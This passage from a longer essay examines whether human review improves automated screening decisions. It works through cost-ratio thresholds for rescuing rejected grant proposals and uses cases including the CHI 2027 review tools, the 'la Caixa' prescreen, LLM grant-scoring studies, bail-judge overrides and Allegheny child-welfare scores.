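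Rejecting a paper at this stage would thus have taken three people, and presumably any one of them could have prevented it. In principle that is strong protection against false rejections, but whether it would have worked depends on how many rejections the chairs had to confirm. Crichton (2026), in a post on the social network Mastodon, described the new phase as one in which chairs read AI-generated summaries to reject 40–50% of submissions. At the previous year's volume, that would be about 2,700 to 3,400 papers, and one of the papers chairs would have to confirm each rejection. The same day, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and to name the language model.

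Two days later, a fuller policy, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), listed the fourth tool, the rubric report, as not used in that year's peer review. The organisers may have decided this before the complaints. Either way, leaving it out was sensible. A chair who is told that an author's name appears on page three can check that page. If she is told that the evidence doesn't support the claims, she has to read the paper to check, and she will read it with that answer already in mind.

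Cox and colleagues state that no AI system decides whether CHI accepts or rejects a paper, but they concede that "simply saying 'human in the loop' is not sufficient." They write that human involvement protects authors only if the organisers are clear about what the software produces, who sees it, what those people should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it. Most policies leave out the last item. For each tool, they aim to explain how they tested it and its known limits, and they plan to report on the results after the conference.

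Cox and colleagues also defend having the tools. Human reviewers at other conferences had passed papers citing publications that do not appear to exist, and GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, later found these citations by automated checking. Cox and colleagues conclude only that people and software fail in different ways, so a narrow check can help a person notice something she would have missed.

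### When the last word is only a signature

A person can be held responsible for a decision without being able to change it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of a highly automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. Designers, managers and machines share control of the system, but the person closest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology.

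One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had given them little practice. They made mistakes, and the way the system handed over control made those mistakes more likely, but public attention focused on the pilots.

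An associate chair with a pile of flagged papers is in a milder version of the same position. If she confirms a bad rejection, the record will include her name and her decision, but not the deadline she faced or how persuasive the critic's report was. *Human Oversight* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that people often wrongly assume operators have the authority to decide and proper means of overriding the system. If either is missing, requiring someone to answer for the decision makes that person a scapegoat.

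Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, objects to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, citing experiments in which they defer to bad automated advice and overrule good advice. He also argues that the policies do harm because they legitimise flawed systems without correcting them. An agency that could never justify letting a doubtful tool decide alone can make the tool acceptable by having an official sign off on its decisions. This gives everyone involved a false sense of security and lets both the agency and the vendor blame the official when something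 goes wrong.

Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered a commercial risk score when sentencing him, even though the company that produced it kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court expressed doubts about such scores and required written warnings to accompany them. It still let courts use them, partly because the judge could disagree with the score and the score had not determined the sentence.

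Health insurance is a starker example. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged the claims as mismatched. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, patients gained nothing from having a licensed doctor make the final decision. SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's history and circumstances would forbid such reviews, but a regulator would have to check for them.

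### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of a human last word can reply that Green is testing it against a claim they never made. They want someone who answers for the decision, listens to the people affected or makes the decision herself, and she can do that without catching more errors than she causes. The reply is fair, but it holds only if she judges the case herself. An overseer who cannot tell a bad verdict from a good one can explain it only by repeating the critic's report. An employee who always upholds the software gives applicants nobody to persuade. A doctor who signs after a second has not made the decision in the sense meant by people who think a doctor must.

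That is a reason to repair oversight. An institution can give reviewers more time, require them to write their own reasons, or have two people confirm each decision separately. It can also assign blame according to control, so that whoever chose the tool and set the workload answers for a bad rejection along with the chair who signed it. But if three people have to sign, each may assume that the other two have read the paper.

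A more economical repair saves human attention for the cases where the software is least sure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this under British law. If a model gives one outcome the probability p, they measure its uncertainty by the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is one half. The institution picks a threshold, and above it the software withholds its prediction and a person decides unaided. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, people would get the cases where p lies between about 0.32 and 0.68. These are the near-even cases, where a reviewer has the best chance of improving on the critic.

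Sending the applications a model is unsure about to manual review can disadvantage groups that banks used to turn away. Lenders often have thinner records on these groups, so the model tends to be less certain about them. Their applications would go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer picked up the file. Two applicants with similar finances could go through different procedures because one belongs to a group with less data behind it. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this disadvantage can count as a detriment under the Equality Act 2010, so human review, which is usually presented as a protection for the applicant, may give her grounds to complain. They prefer that the software always show its prediction and add a warning flag when it is unsure, though they are unsure whether the flag improves decisions.

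Green proposes that we stop treating the human reviewer as the safeguard and put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its officials catch the algorithm's errors, it could not cite their presence as a reason for adopting it.

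A conference has no electorate, but it could follow most of this. It could run the critic on last year's papers, plant some wrong verdicts, measure how many its chairs overturn, and publish the results with the prompt before using the system on new submissions. The CHI organisers' account of their testing covers some of these steps, and meeting Echtler's request would cover more.

Green's rule keeps the old process in place until the required proof is provided, but nobody has had to prove that the old process works. Cox and colleagues make this point about their own conference, where overloaded volunteers miss things and apply different standards in different parts of the programme. Meehl would have pressed the point harder and asked for the chairs' track record too. The burden of proof is easiest to justify when an agency wants to use software to take away someone's benefits or liberty,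 because that person did not choose the experiment and may not be able to undo its result. For a tool that looks for missing references, a short trial and a published error rate would probably be enough.

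## The case for letting people rescue what the critic rejects

Suppose the critic rejects a paper that a chair thinks is probably poor but might be good. Meehl's followers would have her uphold the rejection. People who want a human to make the final decision would leave it to her, without telling her how to decide. Supporters of the third position compare the consequences of each mistake. In early screening, a false pass leads to one more review, while a false rejection is final, so they conclude that rescuing papers should be easy, even if most of those rescued are poor.

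### How sure a reviewer has to be

Let q be the chance that a failed proposal is good, L the cost of a false rejection and c the cost of a false pass. A reviewer who confirms the failure makes a mistake only if the proposal is good, so her expected cost is qL. If she rescues it, she makes a mistake only if it is poor, so her expected cost is (1 − q)c. Rescuing is cheaper when

(1 − q)c < qL,

which rearranges to

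q > c/(c + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold that a proposal's chance of being good must exceed. If both errors do equal harm, the threshold is one half, as in the earlier test of whether overrides improve accuracy. If a false rejection does nine times as much harm as a false pass (L = 9c), the threshold is 10%, and a reviewer who thinks a proposal is 85% likely to be poor should still send it on.

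A funder has to decide how many wasted reviews it would accept to save one good proposal. It doesn't have to put a price on lost science, because only the ratio of the two losses matters.

Meehl's followers can reasonably reply that the funder could build these costs into the critic. A critic that estimates q could apply the 10% bar itself. It would then pass all 100 look-alike papers, since 20 of them are good, and no chair would need to rescue any. A funder should set the critic's threshold properly before asking people to make up for a bad one. After that, a rescue helps only if the reviewer has noticed something the critic missed.

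### A mediocre reviewer who is worth having

A hypothetical funder receives 5,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are good. The critic fails 8% of the good proposals (80) and 25% of the poor ones (1,000), so a failed proposal has a 7.4% chance of being good. If L = 9c, that chance is below the bar, and a reviewer with no other information should confirm every failure.

Now a reviewer reads each failed proposal quickly. She doubts the verdict on 60% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones.

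| Reviewer's reaction | Good | Poor | Chance of being good | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the verdict | 48 | 300 | 13.8% | Rescue |
| Has no doubt | 32 | 700 | 4.4% | Confirm |

She should act on her doubts, because a rejection she doubts has a more than 10% chance of being wrong, while the chance for the others falls further below 10%. Most of her rescues, 300 of 348, are poor. But if each false pass counts as 1 and each false rejection as 9, following her doubts gives a weighted error total of 588, compared with 720 for confirming every failure and 1,000 for rescuing everything. The unweighted number of errors rises from 80 when she confirms every failure to 332 when she follows her doubts, so anyone who scored her on accuracy alone would tell her to stop.

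The saving of 132 full reviews must also offset the time she spends on quick readings. Spread over 1,080 proposals, the saving is about 12% of a full review per proposal, so her quick reading is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that.

A reviewer adds nothing if she is as likely to doubt the rejection of a poor proposal as of a good one. Suppose she doubts 40% of the critic's rejections in each group. The proposals whose rejection she doubts still have a 7.4% chance of being good, so by the rule she should confirm every rejection, and the funder has paid for a reading that changes no decisions. If she acts on her doubts anyway, the cost rises to 832.

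The critic rejects 12.5 poor proposals for every good one. If rejecting a good proposal is as bad as accepting a poor one, the reviewer's doubts justify overruling the critic only if she doubts rejections of good proposals more than 12.5 times as often as rejections of poor ones. Few people reading quickly could manage that. If a false rejection is nine times as bad, the ratio only has to exceed about 1.4, and hers is 2.

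### What a lost proposal is worth

The ratio of nine in this example is invented, but a funder can estimate c fairly easily. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, 2024) put the cost of choosing projects for the "la Caixa" Foundation's main biomedical programme at about 3% of the money it awards. In 2023 the programme had just over €25 million to award and received 493 applications, so selection cost roughly €1,500 per application, including interviews.

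After a false rejection, the grant money goes to another project, so the foundation loses only the difference in value between the two. Suppose the lost project would have received €500,000, the most a single institution can get, and was worth a tenth more than its replacement. Then L is €50,000, about 33 times the cost of a review, and the bar falls to about 3%. If the lost project was worth only a hundredth more, L is €5,000 and the bar rises to 23%.

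The case for easy rescue depends on the difference usually being large, and the foundation's rankings give some reason to doubt that it is. In 2020, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places in a ranking of 12 between the remote reviews and the interviews. If experts disagree this much about the finalists, a funder that loses one of them may lose little on average, because it could not reliably have picked the better project.

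A rejected applicant may lose much more than science does. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) discusses a 2018 Dutch study of early-career researchers with nearly identical scores just above or just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The Dutch team did not find that research done with the first grant explained the gap. A rejection can therefore hold back a career even when nobody can identify better science that went undone. These applicants had all received a full review, and an early rejection by software might discourage people more or less than a rejection after full review.

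The burden of a false pass also varies, because it depends on how hard it is to find someone willing to write another review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a personal communication that researchers refuse nine in ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees most of Britain's public research funding. At that rate, UKRI would send about 30 requests to get three reviews of one rescued proposal. The more overloaded reviewers are, the higher the bar for rescuing a proposal should be, although overload is also the usual reason for installing a critic.

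### Three models and two readers

The "la Caixa" Foundation has published more about its screening than most funders. Its biomedical programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funded 6.7% of them in 2023. Its automated critic consists of three small language models built for biomedical text. The developers trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores peer reviewers gave them, leaving out applicants' personal and institutional details. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant scores below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. The critic fails a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

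Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each failed proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about the verdict, the proposal goes to full review, so it drops out only after five negative judgements. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that wrongly confirming a failure does much more harm than wrongly rescuing a weak proposal, and that the readers must understand this. The "reasonable doubt" standard lets readers act on that difference without estimating a probability.

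Whether one reviewer's doubt should be enough to rescue a proposal depends on how much worse a false rejection is than a false pass. If two such reviewers independently judge the 1,080 failed proposals from the invented example and either can rescue, they let through about 67 good proposals and 510 poor ones. The total cost is 625, compared with 588 for a single reviewer. Only 8.4% of the proposals whose rejection just one reviewer doubts are good, which is below the bar. Requiring both reviewers to doubt the rejection lowers the total cost to 551. Letting either reviewer rescue becomes the best of these rules once a false rejection is more than about 11 times as bad as a false pass. By the rough figures above, the foundation's rule is right if lost projects tend to be a tenth better than their replacements and wrong if they are a hundredth better.

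### The hidden run of 2022

Before using the screen, the foundation ran it alongside its 2022 competition without letting it affect any decision. All 546 eligible proposals went through normal peer review, so the foundation could later see what happened to the ones the screen would have stopped. Such outcomes are usually unknown because of the selective labels problem.

All three models flagged 116 proposals, a majority of them flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The human readers received all 216, plus 13 that no model had flagged, and knew the pile was mixed. They put 30 of the 116 back. Removing the other 86 would have cut the number of full reviews by 16%.

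None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interviews, to which the foundation invites about 80 applicants a year. If they had been typical proposals, the chance of none reaching the interviews would have been about 1%. The models had clearly picked out weaker work than average, and the readers had not found the exceptions.

The readers had also discarded two proposals that the foundation went on to fund. The models had flagged one of them. The other was among the 13 extras, so in normal use it would have skipped the readers and gone straight to peer review. A live screen would therefore have lost the foundation one project it chose to fund.

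Both projects were very different from what usually succeeds in the programme. Peer reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged one, because some thought its impact would be too local. Rescues are meant to save unusual proposals like these. The models compare each text with past proposals, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that the models may flag work for being too innovative. But the foundation picks its readers partly because they know what usually wins, so they are likely to share this bias against unusual work. A specialist in the proposal's subfield would be more likely to have private information, as the area chair did when she recognised the step that everyone leaves out.

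Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest instead that readers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm because then they needn't justify themselves. This explanation fits the flagged project better than the one no model had flagged, although readers who knew that most of the projects were flagged may have expected all of them to be bad.

One funded project among 116 is a rate of 0.9%. If a proposal needs a 3% chance of funding to justify a full review, the average flagged proposal falls short, and a reader's doubt about the flag would have to more than triple the estimated chance to justify a rescue. But a rate based on a single project is very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%, in which case the foundation should review everything its models flag.

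### Rescues in live use

The foundation has used the screen in real grant rounds since 2023. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that 638 proposals went to peer review in 2025 and 34 won funding.

| Round | Proposals | Failed by the critic | Rescued | Removed | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (hidden) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
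| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

None of the 35 proposals that readers rescued in 2023 won a grant. This doesn't prove that the rescues were a waste, because few proposals in this programme win. At a success rate of 6.7%, 35 proposals picked at random would also win no grants about 9% of the time (0.933³⁵ ≈ 0.09). Interviews are a better guide because more applicants reach them. Thirty-five typical proposals should have produced five or six interviews, and the rescued ones produced one.

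So the rescued proposals were weaker than average, as expected of work that three models had put in the bottom class. But they only needed to be good enough to win funding, and the sample is too small to show whether they were. If each of the 65 proposals rescued in 2022 and 2023 had a 3% chance of funding, there would still be about a 15% chance that none won.

Readers have rescued a larger share of failures since the hidden run, and the screen now removes 11% of all proposals, down from 16%. The readers may be following the advice about costs, or the models may have become worse at finding weak proposals. Either way, the screen now saves about one full review in nine.

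Many of the readers thought the original saving was already too small to justify the trouble. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the screen. The foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature. A stricter critic might remove more of these. In 2023, proposals that one or two models flagged went to peer review as usual. Only one reached an interview, and it did not win a grant.

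The foundation has also planned one project to explain the algorithm's decisions and another to give the public access to it, according to *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025). Researchers could then test and rewrite a draft before submitting it, which would prevent some false rejections without a human reader's help. Others would learn to make bad proposals look good to the algorithm, but peer reviewers would still catch those, so these errors would do little harm.

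### A screen that costs more than it saves

The Spanish critic rejects about a fifth of proposals, but one in an Indian study rejected most of them. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two automated screens on 959 proposals to a national funding programme. A committee had already chosen 323 for peer review and rejected 636.

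One screen looked for keywords that the researchers had listed by hand to match the programme's priorities. The other gave each proposal's stated objectives to a large language model, which judged whether they fitted the programme's themes. Fixed rules also excluded any proposal containing explicitly out-of-scope phrases.

The keyword screen stopped 68 proposals that the committee had chosen, and the language-model screen stopped 175, more than half of them. The costs in the last row apply the invented ratio of nine to these errors:

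| | Keyword screen | Language-model screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 68 | 175 | 0 |
| False passes | 115 | 96 | 636 |
| Proposals failed | 589 | 715 | 0 |
| Good share of the failed | 11.5% | 24.5% | n/a |
| Cost if L = 9c | 727 | 1,671 | 636 |

At that ratio, the funder would do better to send every proposal to peer review than to use either screen alone. The keyword screen is better than no screen only if a false rejection is less than about 7.7 times as bad as a false pass. For the language-model screen, the limit is about 3.1 times. Nagarajappa and colleagues recommend the keyword screen because it rejects fewer good proposals and an auditor can trace each decision to a word, but they do not compare either method with having no screen.

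Human rescue could change this result. Suppose the mediocre reviewer from the invented example checked everything the keyword screen stopped, doubting the rejection of 60% of the good items and 30% of the poor ones. The cost would fall to about 516, which is better than using no screen, provided her time adds little to it. With the language-model screen, her rescues would lower the cost only to 888, which shows that a critic can be too inaccurate for its rejections to be worth reviewing.

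These figures are weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model they used, and some of its 175 false rejections may come from the fixed exclusion rules. The researchers also treat the committee's choices as correct, so if the committee turned down a brilliant proposal, a screen that also rejected it is counted as right. Because the keyword list reflected the same priorities that guided the committee, the comparison may mostly show that screening with a list of a programme's priorities can lead to similar decisions to those of people applying them.

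### How well language models rank proposals

Other tests from 2026 name their models and compare them with reviewers' scores. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used 2,267 applications to two British research councils from 2023. UKRI required them to work in a secure environment without internet access, so they chose six small or medium-sized models that anyone can download. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two people or models put proposals in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

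The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score when the researchers averaged its answers to ten differently worded prompts. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the funding panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panellists. Panellists see the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably makes them agree more.

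Given two applications, the model would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It read only the sections on vision and approach, not those on the team, costs or ethics, so it might do better with the full application.

Sandström and Thelwall ran a smaller test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The average correlation between model and expert scores was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, about half the correlation between reviewers, and came from Gemma 3 27B using only titles and summaries. With the full proposals, the same model's correlation fell to 0.24. The difference may be chance with so few proposals, but a critic whose scores don't improve when it is given the methods may be responding more to the topic and the prose than to the soundness of the plan.

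Both teams suggest using such models for triage. How safe this is depends on how many proposals the critic rejects. Suppose the critic's and the reviewers' scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.26. If the critic rejects the lowest-scoring sixth of proposals, it will reject roughly one in fifteen of those reviewers would place in their top tenth. If it rejects the lowest-scoring half, it will reject nearly one in three of them.

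Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a British network that supports cybersecurity research, had used an AI tool to reject half the applications to its 2026 call before any person had seen them. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the whole review after a backlash.

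CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* offered about £580,000 in total and at most £50,000 per project. Such small grants weaken the case for rescue, because less is lost when a good project is rejected, while a review costs about as much as it would for a larger grant. Thelwall and colleagues would consider letting AI decide alone where expert time costs too much relative to the award. But CRANE had also said it welcomed "speculative and adventurous" ideas, and the Spanish foundation's experience suggests that a critic may misjudge unusual proposals. Rejecting half the proposals with no rescue would make sense only if the tool was much more accurate than Gemma 3 27B or if CRANE would lose very little by missing a good project. A stronger model than those in the British test might rank proposals much better, but a funder should check this on its own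 past applications before relying on it.

UKRI announced a check of this kind two weeks before the CRANE story broke. It will run AI on past applications and compare the results with the human decisions, which puts no applicant at risk. If UKRI treats those decisions as correct, it will have the same problem as the Indian study. It could reduce this problem by asking new reviewers to read the proposals on which the AI and the original panel disagreed.

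Other funders are not ready to go even this far. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* describes a September 2026 workshop at which twenty research organisations said they were using or exploring ways to manage demand, and it lists AI screening among the more experimental ones. The European Research Council forbids its reviewers to ask an AI system for any assessment of a proposal's merit. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), they may not even use a model on their own computer to summarise the proposal to save time. This avoids false rejections by an automated critic, but reviewers must read in full every weak proposal that reaches them.

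### When a false pass does more harm

Where no further review follows, c can be much larger than L, and the same formula leads to the opposite policy, in which vetoes should be easy and rescues hard. If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the bar is 90%. A reviewer should then rescue failed work only if she is at least 90% sure it is good, and veto passed work if she is less than 90% sure. Nagarajappa and colleagues allow for this when they say that strict screening may suit settings where false passes are very harmful.

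Suppose prescribing software passes 10,000 orders, of which 100 would harm the patient. If harming a patient is 49 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe drug, an order should go ahead only when it is at least 98% likely to be safe. Of the orders that pass, 99% are safe, so without further evidence they should all go ahead. A pharmacist then doubts 60 of the harmful orders and 990 of the safe ones. Only about 94% of the orders she doubts are safe, so she should stop them all. Counting each needless delay as 1 unit of harm, her vetoes cut the total harm from 4,900 to 2,950, even though nearly all the orders she stops are safe.

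Rescuing a blocked order takes much stronger evidence. If half the orders that the software blocks are safe, the pharmacist needs a fact at least 49 times as likely to be true of a safe order as of a harmful one. She may know such a fact, for example that this patient has taken the same high dose for years without trouble, but a vague feeling that the software is too cautious is not enough.

In medicine, L isn't always smaller than c. Delaying a vitamin tablet by a day hardly matters, but delaying an antibiotic by a day can kill someone with a severe infection. For the antibiotic, L may equal or exceed c, so the pharmacist should be able to rescue the order quickly.

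The harm from a wrong decision can also change within a single process. Passing a poor grant proposal at the first stage wastes some reviewing time, but passing one at the final committee can waste €500,000, and no later reviewer will catch the mistake. A funder could therefore let one reader rescue a proposal at the start and let one well-founded objection hold up an award at the end.

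## Do overrides improve decisions?

Letting one reader rescue a proposal, or one pharmacist stop an order, improves decisions only if those people are right often enough. An institution can seldom tell this from its ordinary records, because it doesn't find out what would have happened to the work it stopped.

### Three chairs with the same record

Suppose a critic passes 100 papers and a chair vetoes 20 of them. Of the 80 that go on, 12 turn out to be unsound, or 15%. Nobody looks at the other 20 again. The chair's vetoes may have been excellent, useless or harmful:

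| Unsound papers among the 20 vetoed | Unsound share without the vetoes | Unsound share with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 0 | 12% | 15% |

Suppose a chair vetoes 20 papers that an automated critic would have accepted, and 15% of the papers the chair lets through are unsound. If ten of the vetoed papers were unsound, the chair judged well. If three were, the chair did no better than picking at random, and if none were, the chair rejected 20 sound papers. The conference's records would be identical in all three cases because they don't show whether the vetoed papers were sound. This is the selective labels problem, and guessing makes it worse. An analyst who assumes that the vetoed papers resembled the rest will always estimate the critic's own error rate at 15% and conclude that the chair made no difference.

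Full review later tests the papers a chair rescues, but the conference still doesn't learn how many good papers she left among the failures.

### Finding out about the cases that stopped

The safest remedy is to run the critic without showing people its verdicts while they handle every case as before, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in 2022. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar run at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where Google's mammography software processed 9,266 cases. The NHS learned before any patient depended on the software that its threshold needed resetting, because the new cases differed from earlier ones. A hidden run can't show how people will respond once the critic's verdicts count.

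In medicine, people can sometimes find out whether a decision was right by waiting, which isn't possible with a rejected grant proposal. The same researchers tested the software on 115,973 older mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, long enough for many missed cancers to be found. The software detected a quarter of the cancers that doctors had diagnosed between screening rounds.

A conference that already uses a critic can give full reviews to a random sample of the papers the critic fails. If the critic fails 1,000 papers and 8 of the 100 sampled turn out to be good, the conference is probably losing about 80 good papers, though the true number could plausibly be from 40 to 150. If chairs record their own verdicts before the sample is drawn, the reviews also test the chairs' judgment. This requires 100 extra reviews. Courts and hospitals can't do this, since no court would free a random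 sample of the defendants it thought dangerous.

But courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, which is nearly as useful. In an invented group of defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 70% of the group find that 12% of those released miss court or commit a crime. The figure is 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for those who release 90%. Extending the line to 100% suggests a rate of 15% if an algorithm released the whole group, even though no judge has ever done so. The estimate assumes the line stays straight, so it is most reliable where some judges already release nearly everyone.

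### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used a rougher comparison of this kind. It studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could ignore them. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter.

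The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour rating while a better-rated applicant went without a job. Across 91,000 hires by 445 managers, the average exception rate was 22% of the maximum possible. Among managers at the same location choosing from similar pools, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test also helped less at locations where managers made many exceptions. The researchers estimate that it lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one a standard deviation above average.

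Perhaps the managers had noticed that the green applicants in those pools were unusually weak. There is no record of how long applicants who were never hired would have stayed, but managers did hire some applicants they had passed over in an earlier month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. The results were clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds hired first and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

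The managers also did not seem to be choosing people who would leave sooner but produce more. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires, and managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

The data don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after all the green applicants had declined looks like an exception. The pattern held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less. A more important limit for policy is that comparing managers who overrule the test often with those who do so less often can't show whether the second group should stop, because their few exceptions may have been good ones.

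### Judges who overrule a bail recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) has better evidence. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. Judges worked rotating shifts, so those on the same kind of shift received similar defendants. They also had a clear legal goal, because they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended.

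An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended detention for about 16% of them. Judges released 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. In the terms used for papers, these releases were somewhat over 3,000 rescues, and these detentions were somewhat under 4,000 vetoes.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one whatever her skill, because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

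Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ₍ⱼ₎.

Mⱼ is the share of defendants released by judge j who then misbehave. Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the estimated share if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δⱼ means the judge's discretion made her decisions less accurate. The researchers estimated Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ by the method described above, extending the line to full release for each score threshold.

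On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Across roughly 31,000 releases, that is about 750 more defendants who missed court or were arrested. About six judges, or 10%, did better than the algorithm. The rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

These six or so were hard to spot because they resembled the others in politics, demographics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They differed in their use of facts that were in the report on each defendant but that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or a court officer's note about signs of mental illness.

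The researchers checked this by building a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts the first one had. A judge with valuable private information should beat an imitation of herself that lacks it. The better judges did, but the weaker judges did worse than their imitations. What the weaker judges added was therefore mostly noise.

Some of the noise had identifiable sources. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to highly predictive warning signs. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic facts such as race than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the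 defendant had any money.

These results depend heavily on the random assignment of judges. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could only have concluded that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Electoral pressure did not improve judges' overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges went back to normal soon after the vote.

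### Screeners who were given faulty scores

Human discretion did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records on everyone involved. Officials later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong, though most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined what the workers had done with 11,802 reports.

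The workers paid attention to the tool. After it arrived, the share of highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 and the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of the time, compared with around 30% for other reports with the same displayed scores. These extra investigations were mostly not wasted, since the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores that the hotline sent them, compared with 15% of the others.

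Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated fewer of the reports with such scores only in the top band, where dropping a report could require a supervisor's approval (a hard stop). They investigated 66% of all reports labelled as mandatory to investigate, and 57% of those given that label by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could hear the call and open the county's records themselves, which still showed the correct values. The fault meant that workers had information the tool lacked. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Recruits who had only ever worked with a score might not have known where else to look.

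This evidence is limited because the researchers measured the workers mainly against the corrected score, and nobody knows what happened to the children in many of the uninvestigated reports. The results show that people with access to the source data can notice when a tool has malfunctioned, but not that these workers improved on the tool when it was working properly, which is the test the bail judges failed.

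### Radiologists who reject a warning

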